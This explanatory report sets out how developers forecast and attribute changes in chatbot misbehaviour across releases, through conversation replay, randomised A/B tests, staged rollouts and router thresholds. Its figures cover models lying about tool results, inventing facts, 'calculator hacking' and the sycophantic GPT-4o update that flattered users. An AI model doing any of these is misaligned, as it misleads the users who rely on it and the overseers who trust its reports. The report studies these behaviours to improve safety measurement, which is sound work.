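In a replay, the developer takes real conversations that an old model handled and has a new model write the next reply. Both models then get the same prompts, as in a fixed test, and the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask, as in a log. Williams and colleagues, who call their version deployment simulation, applied it to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

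The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the prefix, the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes a reply in an environment that resembles the real product. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then freeze the grading instructions for all 20 categories and count the flagged replies to forecast the rate that users will encounter. After the release, they check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

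Williams and colleagues established after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the audit would have caught calculator hacking beforehand. Calculator hacking is the only new form of misalignment they know of in this traffic, so the result is limited evidence about what the audit might miss. Searches of this kind work better when the prompts match. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same prompts, had a third model propose differences between their answers, and checked each proposal on prompts the third model had not seen. They tested the method by secretly instructing one of two identical models to adopt a persona. The method identified all 36 personas in every run, but only 65% of the prompt topics revealed the persona. This search would also miss a change in behaviour that no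 stored prompt brings out.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One used the scores on Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the categories, and the other assumed that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

In these nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the Challenging Prompts test set predicted 7. Three of the test set's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the test could not register any change. On the other ten cases, replay was right about 9 and the test set about 7, which is only a slight advantage. Much of replay's value comes from detecting changes in behaviour that a test set no longer provokes. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the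 direction of 84% of changes this large.

Most forecasts were closer to the true rates than the exceptions suggest. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so even rough estimates of how common each one was would produce a high correlation.

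For GPT-5.4 the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real outcome. If K of N sampled replies contained the misbehaviour, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The table shows how the results changed as they revised the forecasts and corrected mistakes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to replay if the two methods were equally good.

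| Version | Categories where replay beat the previous rate | p | Categories where replay beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Replay predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates no better than assuming they would be the same as GPT-5.2's. That assumption was hard to beat because the two models misbehaved about equally often in many categories. Replay was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

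The second comparison's final p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that the result should not count as confirmatory. After looking at the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They were right to correct it, and doing so made the rival stronger, but a confirmatory test requires an analysis that is fixed before anyone sees the results. The only forecasts they made entirely before the release gave a p-value of 0.13.

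The worst miss was calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. They forecast that invented facts would fall from 267.7 to 127.2, but the rate rose to 322.3. They were more accurate on lies about tools, in which the model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. They forecast a rise from 65.0 to 198.2, and the actual rate was 206.8.

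### Dividing a change into four parts

A forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to the weights, and the same replays can separate those reasons. Williams and colleagues write r(X) for the rate in model X's real traffic, and r(X→Y) for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment. The arrow in this notation does not stand for a cause.

They make three comparisons for GPT-5.4. Comparing its replay of its own prefixes with its real traffic shows how far the replay environment differs from the product. Comparing its replays of old and new prefixes shows how much the prefixes matter. Comparing its replay of old prefixes with its real traffic gives the whole forecast error. With one more replay, of the old model on its own prefixes, these comparisons extend to a full account of the change from one model to the next, which does not appear in their paper:

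r(X) − r(Y) = [r(X→Y) − r(Y→Y)] + [r(X→X) − r(X→Y)] + [r(X) − r(X→X)] + [r(Y→Y) − r(Y)]

The replay rates cancel, so the equation is always true. The first bracket is the training effect on the old prefixes. The second is the effect of the change in prefixes on the new model. The last two brackets are the mismatches between the replay environment and the real product, one for each model.

Williams and colleagues publish enough figures to fill in every term for the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For each release they give two replay rates, and the second is the new model's rate on the old prefixes. The first must be the old model's rate on its own prefixes, not the forecast made for that model one release earlier, because for hateful content under GPT-5.1 that forecast was 20.2 and the first replay rate is 37.9.

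| Per 100,000 responses | Hateful content, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hateful content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in real traffic | 11.4 → 38.0 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Total change | +26.6 | −20.2 | +35.7 |
| Training | +8.0 | −10.3 | −18.4 |
| Prefixes | +17.7 | −13.3 | +62.5 |
| Mismatch, new model | +0.1 | +3.5 | −11.6 |
| Mismatch, old model | +0.8 | −0.1 | +3.2 |

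For the first column, the training term is 20.2 − 12.2 = 8.0 and the prefix term is 37.9 − 20.2 = 17.7. The new prefixes therefore account for about two thirds of the rise in hateful content under GPT-5.1, and the new model's behaviour on the old prefixes accounts for less than a third.

GPT-5.2 produced a third less sexual content than GPT-5.1 on identical prefixes, yet the rate in use rose by two thirds. An analyst with only the logs would have concluded that the new weights were worse. Of the 13 large changes in the categories that Challenging Prompts covers, this is the only one for which replay predicted the wrong direction for the rate in use, though it may still have been right about the training effect.

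All of these terms are subject to sampling error. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the training part of the rise in hateful content is about 0 to 16, and the interval for the prefix part is about 7 to 28. For sexual content, the 95% interval for the training effect is about −32 to −5.

A developer can narrow these intervals because both models answered the same prefixes. Let b be the number of prefixes on which only the new model fails and c the number on which only the old one fails. Prefixes on which both fail, or neither does, don't affect the difference, so the standard error of b − c is roughly √(b + c). The old model's rate of 12.2 and the new model's rate of 20.2 correspond to about 24 and 40 failures in 200,000. If 15 of the failures were on the same prefixes, then b is 25 and c is 9, and the interval for the difference in rates narrows to about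 2 to 14 per 100,000. She can also replay the old model twice on the same prefixes as a negative control for the whole procedure.

For lies about tools, GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes was 198.2, which is 133.2 above GPT-5.2's rate in use of 65. The rate in use rose by 141.8, so new prefixes and the new model's mismatch together add only 8.6, although that sum could hide large effects in opposite directions. The 133.2 combines the training effect with the old model's mismatch, and separating them requires GPT-5.2's replay of its own prefixes. If that replay gave a rate close to 65, the training effect would account for nearly the whole rise.

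### What the prefix term contains

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from mismatches in the replay environment. Without these mismatches, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Prefixes mattered more for the previous release, GPT-5.2, which helped with violent wrongdoing in 6.2 replies per 100,000 on GPT-5.1's prefixes and 26.2 on its own, more than four times as many. The researchers improved their software during the project, so part of this gap could be an artefact if they ran the two replays with different versions.

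Prefixes can also change because the model changed, even if its users did not. A prefix from the middle of a conversation contains the model's earlier replies, which depend on its weights. Suppose GPT-5 refuses to play a hateful character and GPT-5.1 agrees. In GPT-5.1's own logs, many later prefixes will contain the role-play, and the model will continue it. When GPT-5.1 replays GPT-5's logs, it starts just after a refusal and may well refuse too. The training term then misses most of the harm, which is counted in the prefix term instead.

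The published rates fit this account but don't prove it. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content almost twice as often on its own prefixes as on GPT-5's, and GPT-5.2 produced it almost twice as often on GPT-5.1's prefixes as on its own. Something in the conversations from GPT-5.1's four weeks of traffic drew hateful replies from both models. The cause could have been more hostile users or GPT-5.1's earlier replies. Running the split on opening messages alone would help to distinguish the two, because they contain no model replies.

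Letting the new model continue for several turns would also help, but something would then have to write the user's side. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, which is a good reason to use a single reply when forecasting. Their result is less reassuring for attribution, because an error that leaves the total unchanged can still attribute to prefixes part of a change that came from training. Replay also can't show how people would have adapted to the new model's answers.

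The training term applies only to the old prefixes. Once the new model is in use, the developer can run the old weights on the new prefixes and calculate r(X→X) − r(Y→X), the training effect for the new mix of prefixes.

If the company adds a filter on the day of the release and the replay environment lacks it, the filter's effect is included in the new model's mismatch term, along with any engineering faults. The developer can measure the filter's effect by replaying the same prefixes through the new weights with and without it. She can compare an old and a new system prompt in the same way. Replay can therefore create the combinations of weights and software that are missing from the logs when both changed on the same day.

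### Tools that depend on the outside world

A model's reply increasingly depends on what its tools return, which is hard to reproduce in a replay. A replayed web search finds today's pages, not those of the original date, and a coding agent may need files that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also be dangerous, since it could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch in their ChatGPT replays came from a simpler problem, a difference between their sampling software and the real product's, which they have since fixed.

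They solve this by having another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the method on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The simulating model had access to the original session, so when GPT-5.5 issued the same command as GPT-5.4, it received the same result. The simulator also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

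To test realism, they showed a third model the real and simulated continuations of each session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was built on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might tell the two apart more often. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The simulation is probably least reliable when a new model takes a very different approach to the task, because the original session then offers little guidance.

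OpenAI has since used replay to forecast misbehaviour from simulated internal Codex traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models' flags come from replays of the same tasks, the difference is close to a pure training effect for work that OpenAI's employees do. If Sol's flags come from its original sessions, the comparison also includes a mismatch term.

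### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't access a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat rates, the researchers identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

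An outside researcher would also lack the models' private reasoning. The graders use it for categories such as inventing facts, where the reasoning contradicts what the model tells the user. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is better suited to attribution than these errors suggest. Every model answers the same conversations, so a difference between two models is a training effect. However, that effect is measured on requests from several years ago, with replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the prefixes. WildChat can't provide the prefix term, because nobody outside the company knows how its users' requests have changed. It also consists of chats, and Williams and colleagues would want separate checks before anyone relied on public data for agents that use tools.

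### New uses and very rare failures

Old logs contain only what people did with the old model. If a new model can run a business's accounts for a week, no earlier user will have asked for that, so replay can't show how the new model behaves when someone does. The same applies to a new connector or product. Failures on these new kinds of request first appear in the prefix term, after the release. Replaying the most recent conversations reduces the gap between old and new requests, but it still misses requests that nobody has made yet.

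Detecting rare failures requires a large sample. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and then correcting for their overrepresentation.

Suppose the overall failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and a classifier marks as risky the 1% of prefixes that produce nine of every ten failures. A random sample of 100,000 prefixes yields about 10 failures, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 3.2 per 100,000. If the developer instead draws half of the 100,000 from the risky prefixes, she sees about 450 failures. To estimate the overall rate, she multiplies the failure rate on risky prefixes by 0.01 and the rate on the others by 0.99, then adds the two.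 The standard error falls to about 1.5 per 100,000. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the prefixes not marked as risky, where she expects to see one failure or none, so the method helps little with failures that the classifier misses.

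## Randomised tests, staged releases and changes in access

Replay holds the prompts fixed, so it can't show what people do after they read the new model's answers. A developer can find out by running both models in the product at the same time and assigning users to them at random. Technology companies call this an A/B test. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from industry and universities.

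### What random assignment does to the graph

In an ordinary release, the date, the router and the user's own choice can all affect which model answers. Random assignment replaces all of these causes with a coin toss, so it cuts every arrow into M. No back-door path can then start at M, and seeing which model answered is as informative as setting it:

P(Y | M=m) = P(Y | do(M=m))

Because the weights are assigned at random, the analyst doesn't have to measure the prompts or list the confounders. A holiday or a news story affects both groups alike, apart from chance differences. But randomising the weights doesn't equalise anything the developer changes along with them, so both groups need the same system prompt, filters, logging and grader. Otherwise the test measures the combined effect of all the changes.

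In the invented deployment with high-risk prompts, the rate fell by 59.9 per 100,000, partly because of a holiday. A randomised test during the holiday would have removed the holiday's contribution. With 1.5% of prompts high-risk, the old model's rate is 84.9 and the new model's is 69.9, a difference of 15.0. After the people it refuses leave, only 1% of the new model's prompts are high-risk and its rate is 49.9, so the difference grows to 35.0. What the developer randomises determines whether a test captures the effect of these departures.

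### Messages, conversations or users

| Unit of randomisation | What the comparison includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Effect of the weights on the next reply | Effects that build up over a conversation |
| Conversation | Also the effects of earlier replies in the same conversation | Effects on later conversations |
| User | Also changes in what each user asks, and how often, during the test | People who join because of what they hear about the release |

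Randomising by message gives a training effect, much as replay does, but with live tools and the real software. It averages the effect over conversation prefixes that neither model would have produced alone, since both have contributed replies to them. This can hide harm caused by the new model. For example, if the new model agrees to play a hateful character and the old model receives the next message, the old model may well continue the role-play, which raises its misbehaviour rate too and narrows the gap between the models.

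Randomising whole conversations avoids this problem but still misses lasting effects on users, because the same person uses both models. If one model refuses a request, the user may not come back, and a memory feature can carry notes from conversations with one model into conversations with the other.

A test that randomises users estimates the release's total effect on existing users during the test, provided that one user's version doesn't affect another user's conversations. If users can switch models by hand, the analyst should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because users who switch differ from those who don't. If a fifth of the new group switches back to the old model, the measured effect shrinks by roughly a fifth.

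User-level tests also need to measure bad responses per assigned user, because the rate per response can change when a new model changes how much people use it. Suppose two groups of equal size each receive 100 bad responses. The old model's group receives 100,000 responses in total, while the new model's group receives 125,000 because its users like the model and send more homework questions. The misbehaviour rate is then 100 per 100,000 responses for the old model and 80 for the new one, although the number of bad responses per user is the same.

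### Sample size

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses.

| Fall in the rate (per 100,000) | Responses per group | Expected bad responses, old and new model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 80 | 350,000 | 350 and 280 |
| 100 to 50 | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
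| 5 to 4 | 7.1 million | 350 and 280 |
| 5 to 2.5 | 940,000 | 47 and 24 |

The number of bad responses the developer must observe to detect a fall in the misbehaviour rate depends only on the relative size of the fall. When misbehaviour is rarer, the developer needs more traffic to collect that number.

Responses from the same user are not independent. A person who wants hateful text will ask for it repeatedly, so 20 of his responses tell the analyst less than one response from each of 20 people. If every user contributes k responses and the correlation between two responses to the same user is ρ, a user-level test needs more responses by a factor of

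1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The first test in the table then needs about 690,000 responses per group, and the third needs almost 14 million. A few very heavy users raise the factor further. Grading one random response per user avoids the problem, but a person who writes once a week counts as much as one who writes all day, so the result is no longer the rate per response.

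A classifier that picks out sensitive messages can reduce the amount of grading needed. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a model answered 10% of these badly and its successor 8%, the rate across all messages would fall from 5 to 4 per 100,000. To detect this change, the developer would need to grade about 3,200 sensitive messages from each group, instead of 7.1 million random ones. But finding those 3,200 would still take more than 6 million messages, so about as many people would have to take part. In tests that randomise conversations or users, the developer should apply the classifier only to opening messages, since a model's replies can affect whether later messages are sensitive.

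Some safeguards may be tested offline partly because such events are rare. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These figures come from internal evaluations that used conversations built to resemble high-risk situations, so they measure the effect of the notes when they are needed but not how much harm the notes prevent in ordinary use.

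### Leaving people on the less safe model

A control group receives a model that the developer may believe is worse, and the table can be used to estimate how many extra bad responses result. If 350,000 responses come from an old model with a rate of 100 instead of a new one with a rate of 80, people receive about 70 more bad responses. The larger test needed to detect a fall from 5 to 4 also produces about 70 extra. A test to show that a new model halves the rate produces only about 24, whatever the starting rate. Seventy extra bad responses may be acceptable to learn whether the training worked if they are merely flattering, but not if they encourage suicide.

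Whether a randomised test is acceptable also depends on how sure the developer is that the new model is better. Doctors generally accept a randomised trial when they are truly unsure which treatment is better, and a developer often has good reason to be unsure, since a retrained model can be worse than its predecessor. A staged release also needs no extra exposure if the company can only move users over gradually. Some users have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random does no more harm than choosing them by country. The case for randomising is weaker when the company could switch everyone immediately, especially as chatbot users, unlike patients in a trial, have seldom agreed to take part.

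Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, does not allow a long-term control group on instructions it strongly believes are worse. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of user-randomised tests of Ash's system prompt, each lasting about 48 hours. Clinicians reviewed every candidate prompt before any user saw it, and the company monitored safety and had an automatic rollback in place. Because no group kept the original prompt, the researchers had to estimate the total improvement over it by multiplying the gains from separate rounds.

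Developers can also make the control group smaller. If the new model handles four fifths of the test traffic, detecting a fall from 100 to 80 bad responses per 100,000 takes about 235,000 responses from the old model and 940,000 from the new one. Compared with an equal split, this reduces the avoidable bad responses from about 70 to 47 but requires two thirds more grading. Stopping early when the difference is clear would prevent more bad responses, provided the analyst sets a stricter threshold for each check, because checking an ordinary test every day until it looks significant produces many false alarms.

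### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, after tests on a small share of users looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. They didn't measure sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it either.

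*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, made people more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users, but OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April. Three days later the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

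Random assignment made the comparison between HH and its predecessor fair, but the live test measured user approval, which was the wrong outcome. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. Training a model to win approval raises approval in a live test whether the answers have become more useful or just more flattering, so the test could not have caught a mistake in the training signal.

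The choice of control group would have limited even a test that measured sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the March version that the company restored. Comparing HH with GG would have shown only how much worse HH was than a model that was already sycophantic.

### Live tests that measured misbehaviour

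OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% lower for paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar size of the falls in the live and fixed-message tests suggests that the new weights caused most of the fall in real use. OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and gives no sample sizes with them, but if 3% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, only about 700 independent responses per group would be enough to detect a fall this large.

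The tests of Ash show why safety outcomes belong in routine experiments. One candidate prompt in the fourth round was meant to make replies shorter and more conversational. Its effect on the share of users who came back the next day was acceptable, but 13.78% of messages in its group were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% in the control group. The company rejected the prompt. Both groups used the same weights, so the increase was a context effect, and it was larger than many differences between models. About 100 independent messages per group would have been enough to detect it.

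The same candidate had 10 safety violations per 100,000 messages, compared with 18 for the control. Chance could easily explain this difference, because confirming it would take about 340,000 messages per group and a round of testing produces only thousands of conversations.

Testing several candidates and keeping the best one creates another error, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The winner is usually a good version that was also lucky, so its measured advantage is too large. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by pulling each result towards the average of all the candidates:

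adjusted gain = μ + b(y − μ),  with  b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here y is the measured gain, s is its standard error, μ is the average gain over all 19 candidates, and τ is how much the true gains vary. In the last round, next-day return rose by 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%. With μ at 1.02% and τ at 1.88%, b is 0.27 and the adjusted gain is 2.53%. Over all eight rounds, the correction reduces the total gain from 29.4% to 13.2%. A developer that picks the candidate with the lowest measured misbehaviour rate should likewise expect a higher rate after release.

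### Effects that take months

Most A/B tests in industry last two weeks or less, but some effects on users take much longer to appear. Sigerson and colleagues' experts broadly agreed that short and long tests seldom give opposite results. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts listed changes to content quality among the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer quality filters. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years.

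Safety training may well be one of these exceptions, since it often removes something that users enjoy at first. Even when a short test gets the direction of the effect right, it can miss much of the total effect. The experts report that a change in social media ranking can take about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily use. If users who were refused left the invented chatbot at that speed, a two-week test would show a difference of roughly 20 per 100,000 instead of the eventual 35.

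### Releases that reach some groups first

Companies often release a change by region, subscription tier or account. If chance sets the order, the people who are still waiting form a proper control group. If not, an analyst can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the group that is still waiting from the change in the group that went first:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

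A is the rate in the first group, B is the rate in the waiting group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the release. The groups may start with different rates. The analyst assumes only that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the release.

OpenAI's staged release of age prediction in January 2026 created an opportunity to use this design. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 and restricts content such as violent role-play if it does. The European Union was to receive the system some weeks later. Suppose the rate of violent content fell from 40 to 30 per 100,000 in the first countries and from 20 to 18 in the EU before the system arrived there. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 8 per 100,000. This is a context effect,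 because age prediction changes the deployment layer and not the weights.

That estimate assumes that outside events changed both rates by the same number of bad responses. If they instead reduced both rates by the same percentage, the EU's 10% fall implies that the rate in the first countries would have fallen from 40 to 36 without the release, and the release's effect is only 6. The data from before the release may show which assumption fits better. Neither assumption holds if school holidays fall in different weeks or a regional news story changes what people ask. The result also applies only to the group that got the release first. In OpenAI's GPT-5 test, sycophancy fell more for paying users than for free ones, so releasing to paying users first might overstate the effect on everyone else.

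Outside researchers can keep changes in users from affecting their results by sending the same prompts throughout. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with five chatbots, including Mistral's, while Mistral was moving accounts to a new interface in phases. After the researchers' account moved in late September, the Mistral chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long and its stated confidence dropped. Comparing it with the other four helps check whether that month's news affected all the chatbots' answers. Mistral doesn't state which model the new interface uses for its longer reasoning, so the change could have come from the weights or the software.

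A staged test in which everybody changes at once has no unchanged group for comparison. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used chatbots with an extension that hid its safety warnings in the first week and showed them in the second. The extension flagged 43.2% of responses in the first week and 43.9% in the second. The warnings apparently did little to change what people asked, although an unrelated change in their requests could have cancelled out a small effect.

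### Comparing users of the same version

A worldwide launch leaves no group waiting. Tribbia proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks, because a new model rarely improves at everything equally. The estimator first gives each user a quality score,

Qᵢ = Σ_c wᵢ_c · q_c

where wᵢ_c is the share of task c in user i's requests before the later versions arrived, and q_c is the current version's quality on that task. In Tribbia's simulation, the last version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and the rest on writing gets 4.28, and someone with the opposite habits gets 3.90.

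The estimator then subtracts the average score for that version and includes a separate term for each version, which accounts for publicity, seasons and anything else that affected all users at a launch. It then tests whether people with higher scores use the product more than others on the same version. This recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect, compared with 63% without the version terms and 78% for an ordinary difference-in-differences on the same data.

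Past habits are an imperfect measure of a user's tasks, which biases the estimate towards zero. Tribbia corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 0.861, the correlation between users' earlier and later habits. This raises it from 0.876 to 1.017, close to the true value of 1. The same correction makes the estimated effect on session length less accurate, raising it from 0.396 to 0.459 when the true value is 0.400.

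These results come from synthetic data in which coders and writers differ only in ways the model can account for. Real demand for coding help may grow faster than demand for poetry for reasons unrelated to quality, which would violate the same kind of assumption that difference-in-differences relies on. The outcomes also measured engagement, and HH shows that engagement can rise when a model becomes more sycophantic. A developer could use each task's failure rate on a fixed test in place of quality, and misbehaviour in the logs in place of engagement, but the estimator would still miss any improvement that was the same for every task, because it subtracts the average.

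### Assignment by risk

OpenAI's safety router sends the hardest messages to the safer model, so its assignment of models is far from random. In this invented example, the safer model fails half as often as the other model on both kinds of message.

| | Default model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Acute distress: messages received | 100 | 900 |
| Acute distress: failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Mild distress: messages received | 8,100 | 900 |
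| Mild distress: failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The safer model appears to fail two and a half times as often because half of the messages it receives come from people in acute distress. An executive who saw only the bottom row might switch the router off.

Users' choices cause a similar problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, graded 15,555 health conversations that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. The share with a high-risk answer rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and the small "mini" models did worse than the full-size ones. The newer models may have given worse advice, but they also served later users with different questions. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations are more likely to be rated high-risk, other things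 equal. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being high-risk, 14% of conversations with five answers will contain at least one, as will 26% of those with ten.

A router with a fixed threshold makes a fairer comparison possible. Suppose it scores each message for distress from 0 to 1 and diverts everything from 0.8 upwards. Messages that score 0.79 and 0.81 are almost equally fraught, but different models answer them. In a regression discontinuity design, the analyst fits a line to the failure rate on each side of the threshold c and measures the jump between them:

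effect at c = lim E[Y | s] as s falls to c − lim E[Y | s] as s rises to c

If the lines meet the threshold at 6% on the default side and 3% on the safer side, the safer model halves failures on borderline messages. This result is weak evidence about the most desperate messages, which are far from the threshold. The comparison is also invalid if crossing the threshold triggers something else, such as a crisis hotline notice, or if users learn to avoid crossing it. Avoidance is a real risk because the head of ChatGPT explained the router in a statement, reproduced by Willison, after GPT-4o users reacted strongly. An unusual number of messages just under the threshold would be a warning sign of avoidance. A developer could get a more reliable estimate by assigning borderline messages to the two models at random.

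Age prediction may offer a similar threshold, although ChatGPT also applies the restrictions when its estimate of someone's age is uncertain, and adults can remove them by verifying their age with a selfie. If bad responses are 6 per 100,000 lower just past the threshold, but only 75% of accounts there keep the restrictions, the effect on those accounts is a reduction of 6 / 0.75, or 8 per 100,000. Usage limits may also provide a threshold. When GPT-5 launched, a mini model took over once a user reached the limit, so a developer could compare the last replies before the limit with the first ones after it.

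No developer appears to have published such an estimate for a safety router, and outsiders can't easily produce one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the ChatGPT website and the API behaved very differently, though both supposedly used the same model. It also notes that researchers have no way to test the router automatically at scale.

### Changes in who may use a service

A company can also change who uses its model without changing the model. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for people under 18, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. On the graph this is a direct change to U, and any resulting change in the misbehaviour rate is a context effect. If minors had received 10% of responses, with a rate of 200 per 100,000 compared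 with 50 for adults, the ban would have lowered the overall rate from 65 to 50 without making adults' responses any safer. If adults had the higher rate, because they ask for more violent or sexual stories, the ban would have raised the overall rate.

The rate among adults is a useful check because it should stay the same if the company changed only who may use the service. A fall would suggest that the weights, filters or measurement had changed as well. The check depends on knowing who is an adult, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes doubts about the planned age verification. Teenagers who pass as adults would raise the apparent adult rate if they get more bad responses than adults do.

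Character.AI promised to ban minors from talking to its chatbots by 25 November and limited their chat time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Some teenagers may have left as soon as they heard the news. A comparison of the weeks on either side of 25 November would miss these departures, so the earlier period should end before the announcement on 29 October.

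Withdrawing a model changes M for people who would not have chosen the replacement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. The removal moved GPT-4o's devoted users to other models, so comparing their conversations just before and just after it would come closer to measuring a training effect than comparing the two models' ordinary users. The restoration is much less useful because the people who went back to GPT-4o chose to do so.

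## Errors in what is logged and how it is graded

A developer sees only the share of logged responses that a grader flags, so a change in what is logged (L on the causal graph) or in how it is graded (G) can look like a change in the model. Replays and randomised tests prevent this confusion only if the logging and grading treat both models' responses alike.

### Conversations missing from the log

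The conversations that Williams and colleagues left out, such as temporary chats and those with attachments, are not a random sample. Someone who wants help with something illegal may well choose a temporary chat, and someone who uploads a contract asks different questions from someone who types a single line. By Bayes' rule,

logged rate = true rate × P(L = 1 | bad response) / P(L = 1)

If the log captures bad responses half as often as responses in general, the logged rate is half the true rate. If this fraction stays constant, it cancels out when a developer divides one month's rate by another's, but if it changes, it creates a false trend. In the invented example where 1% of prompts try to obtain hateful text, the overall rate starts at 29.9 per 100,000. If half of the hostile prompts move to temporary chats, which are not logged, the logged rate falls to 20.0, although the model produces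 as much hateful text as before.

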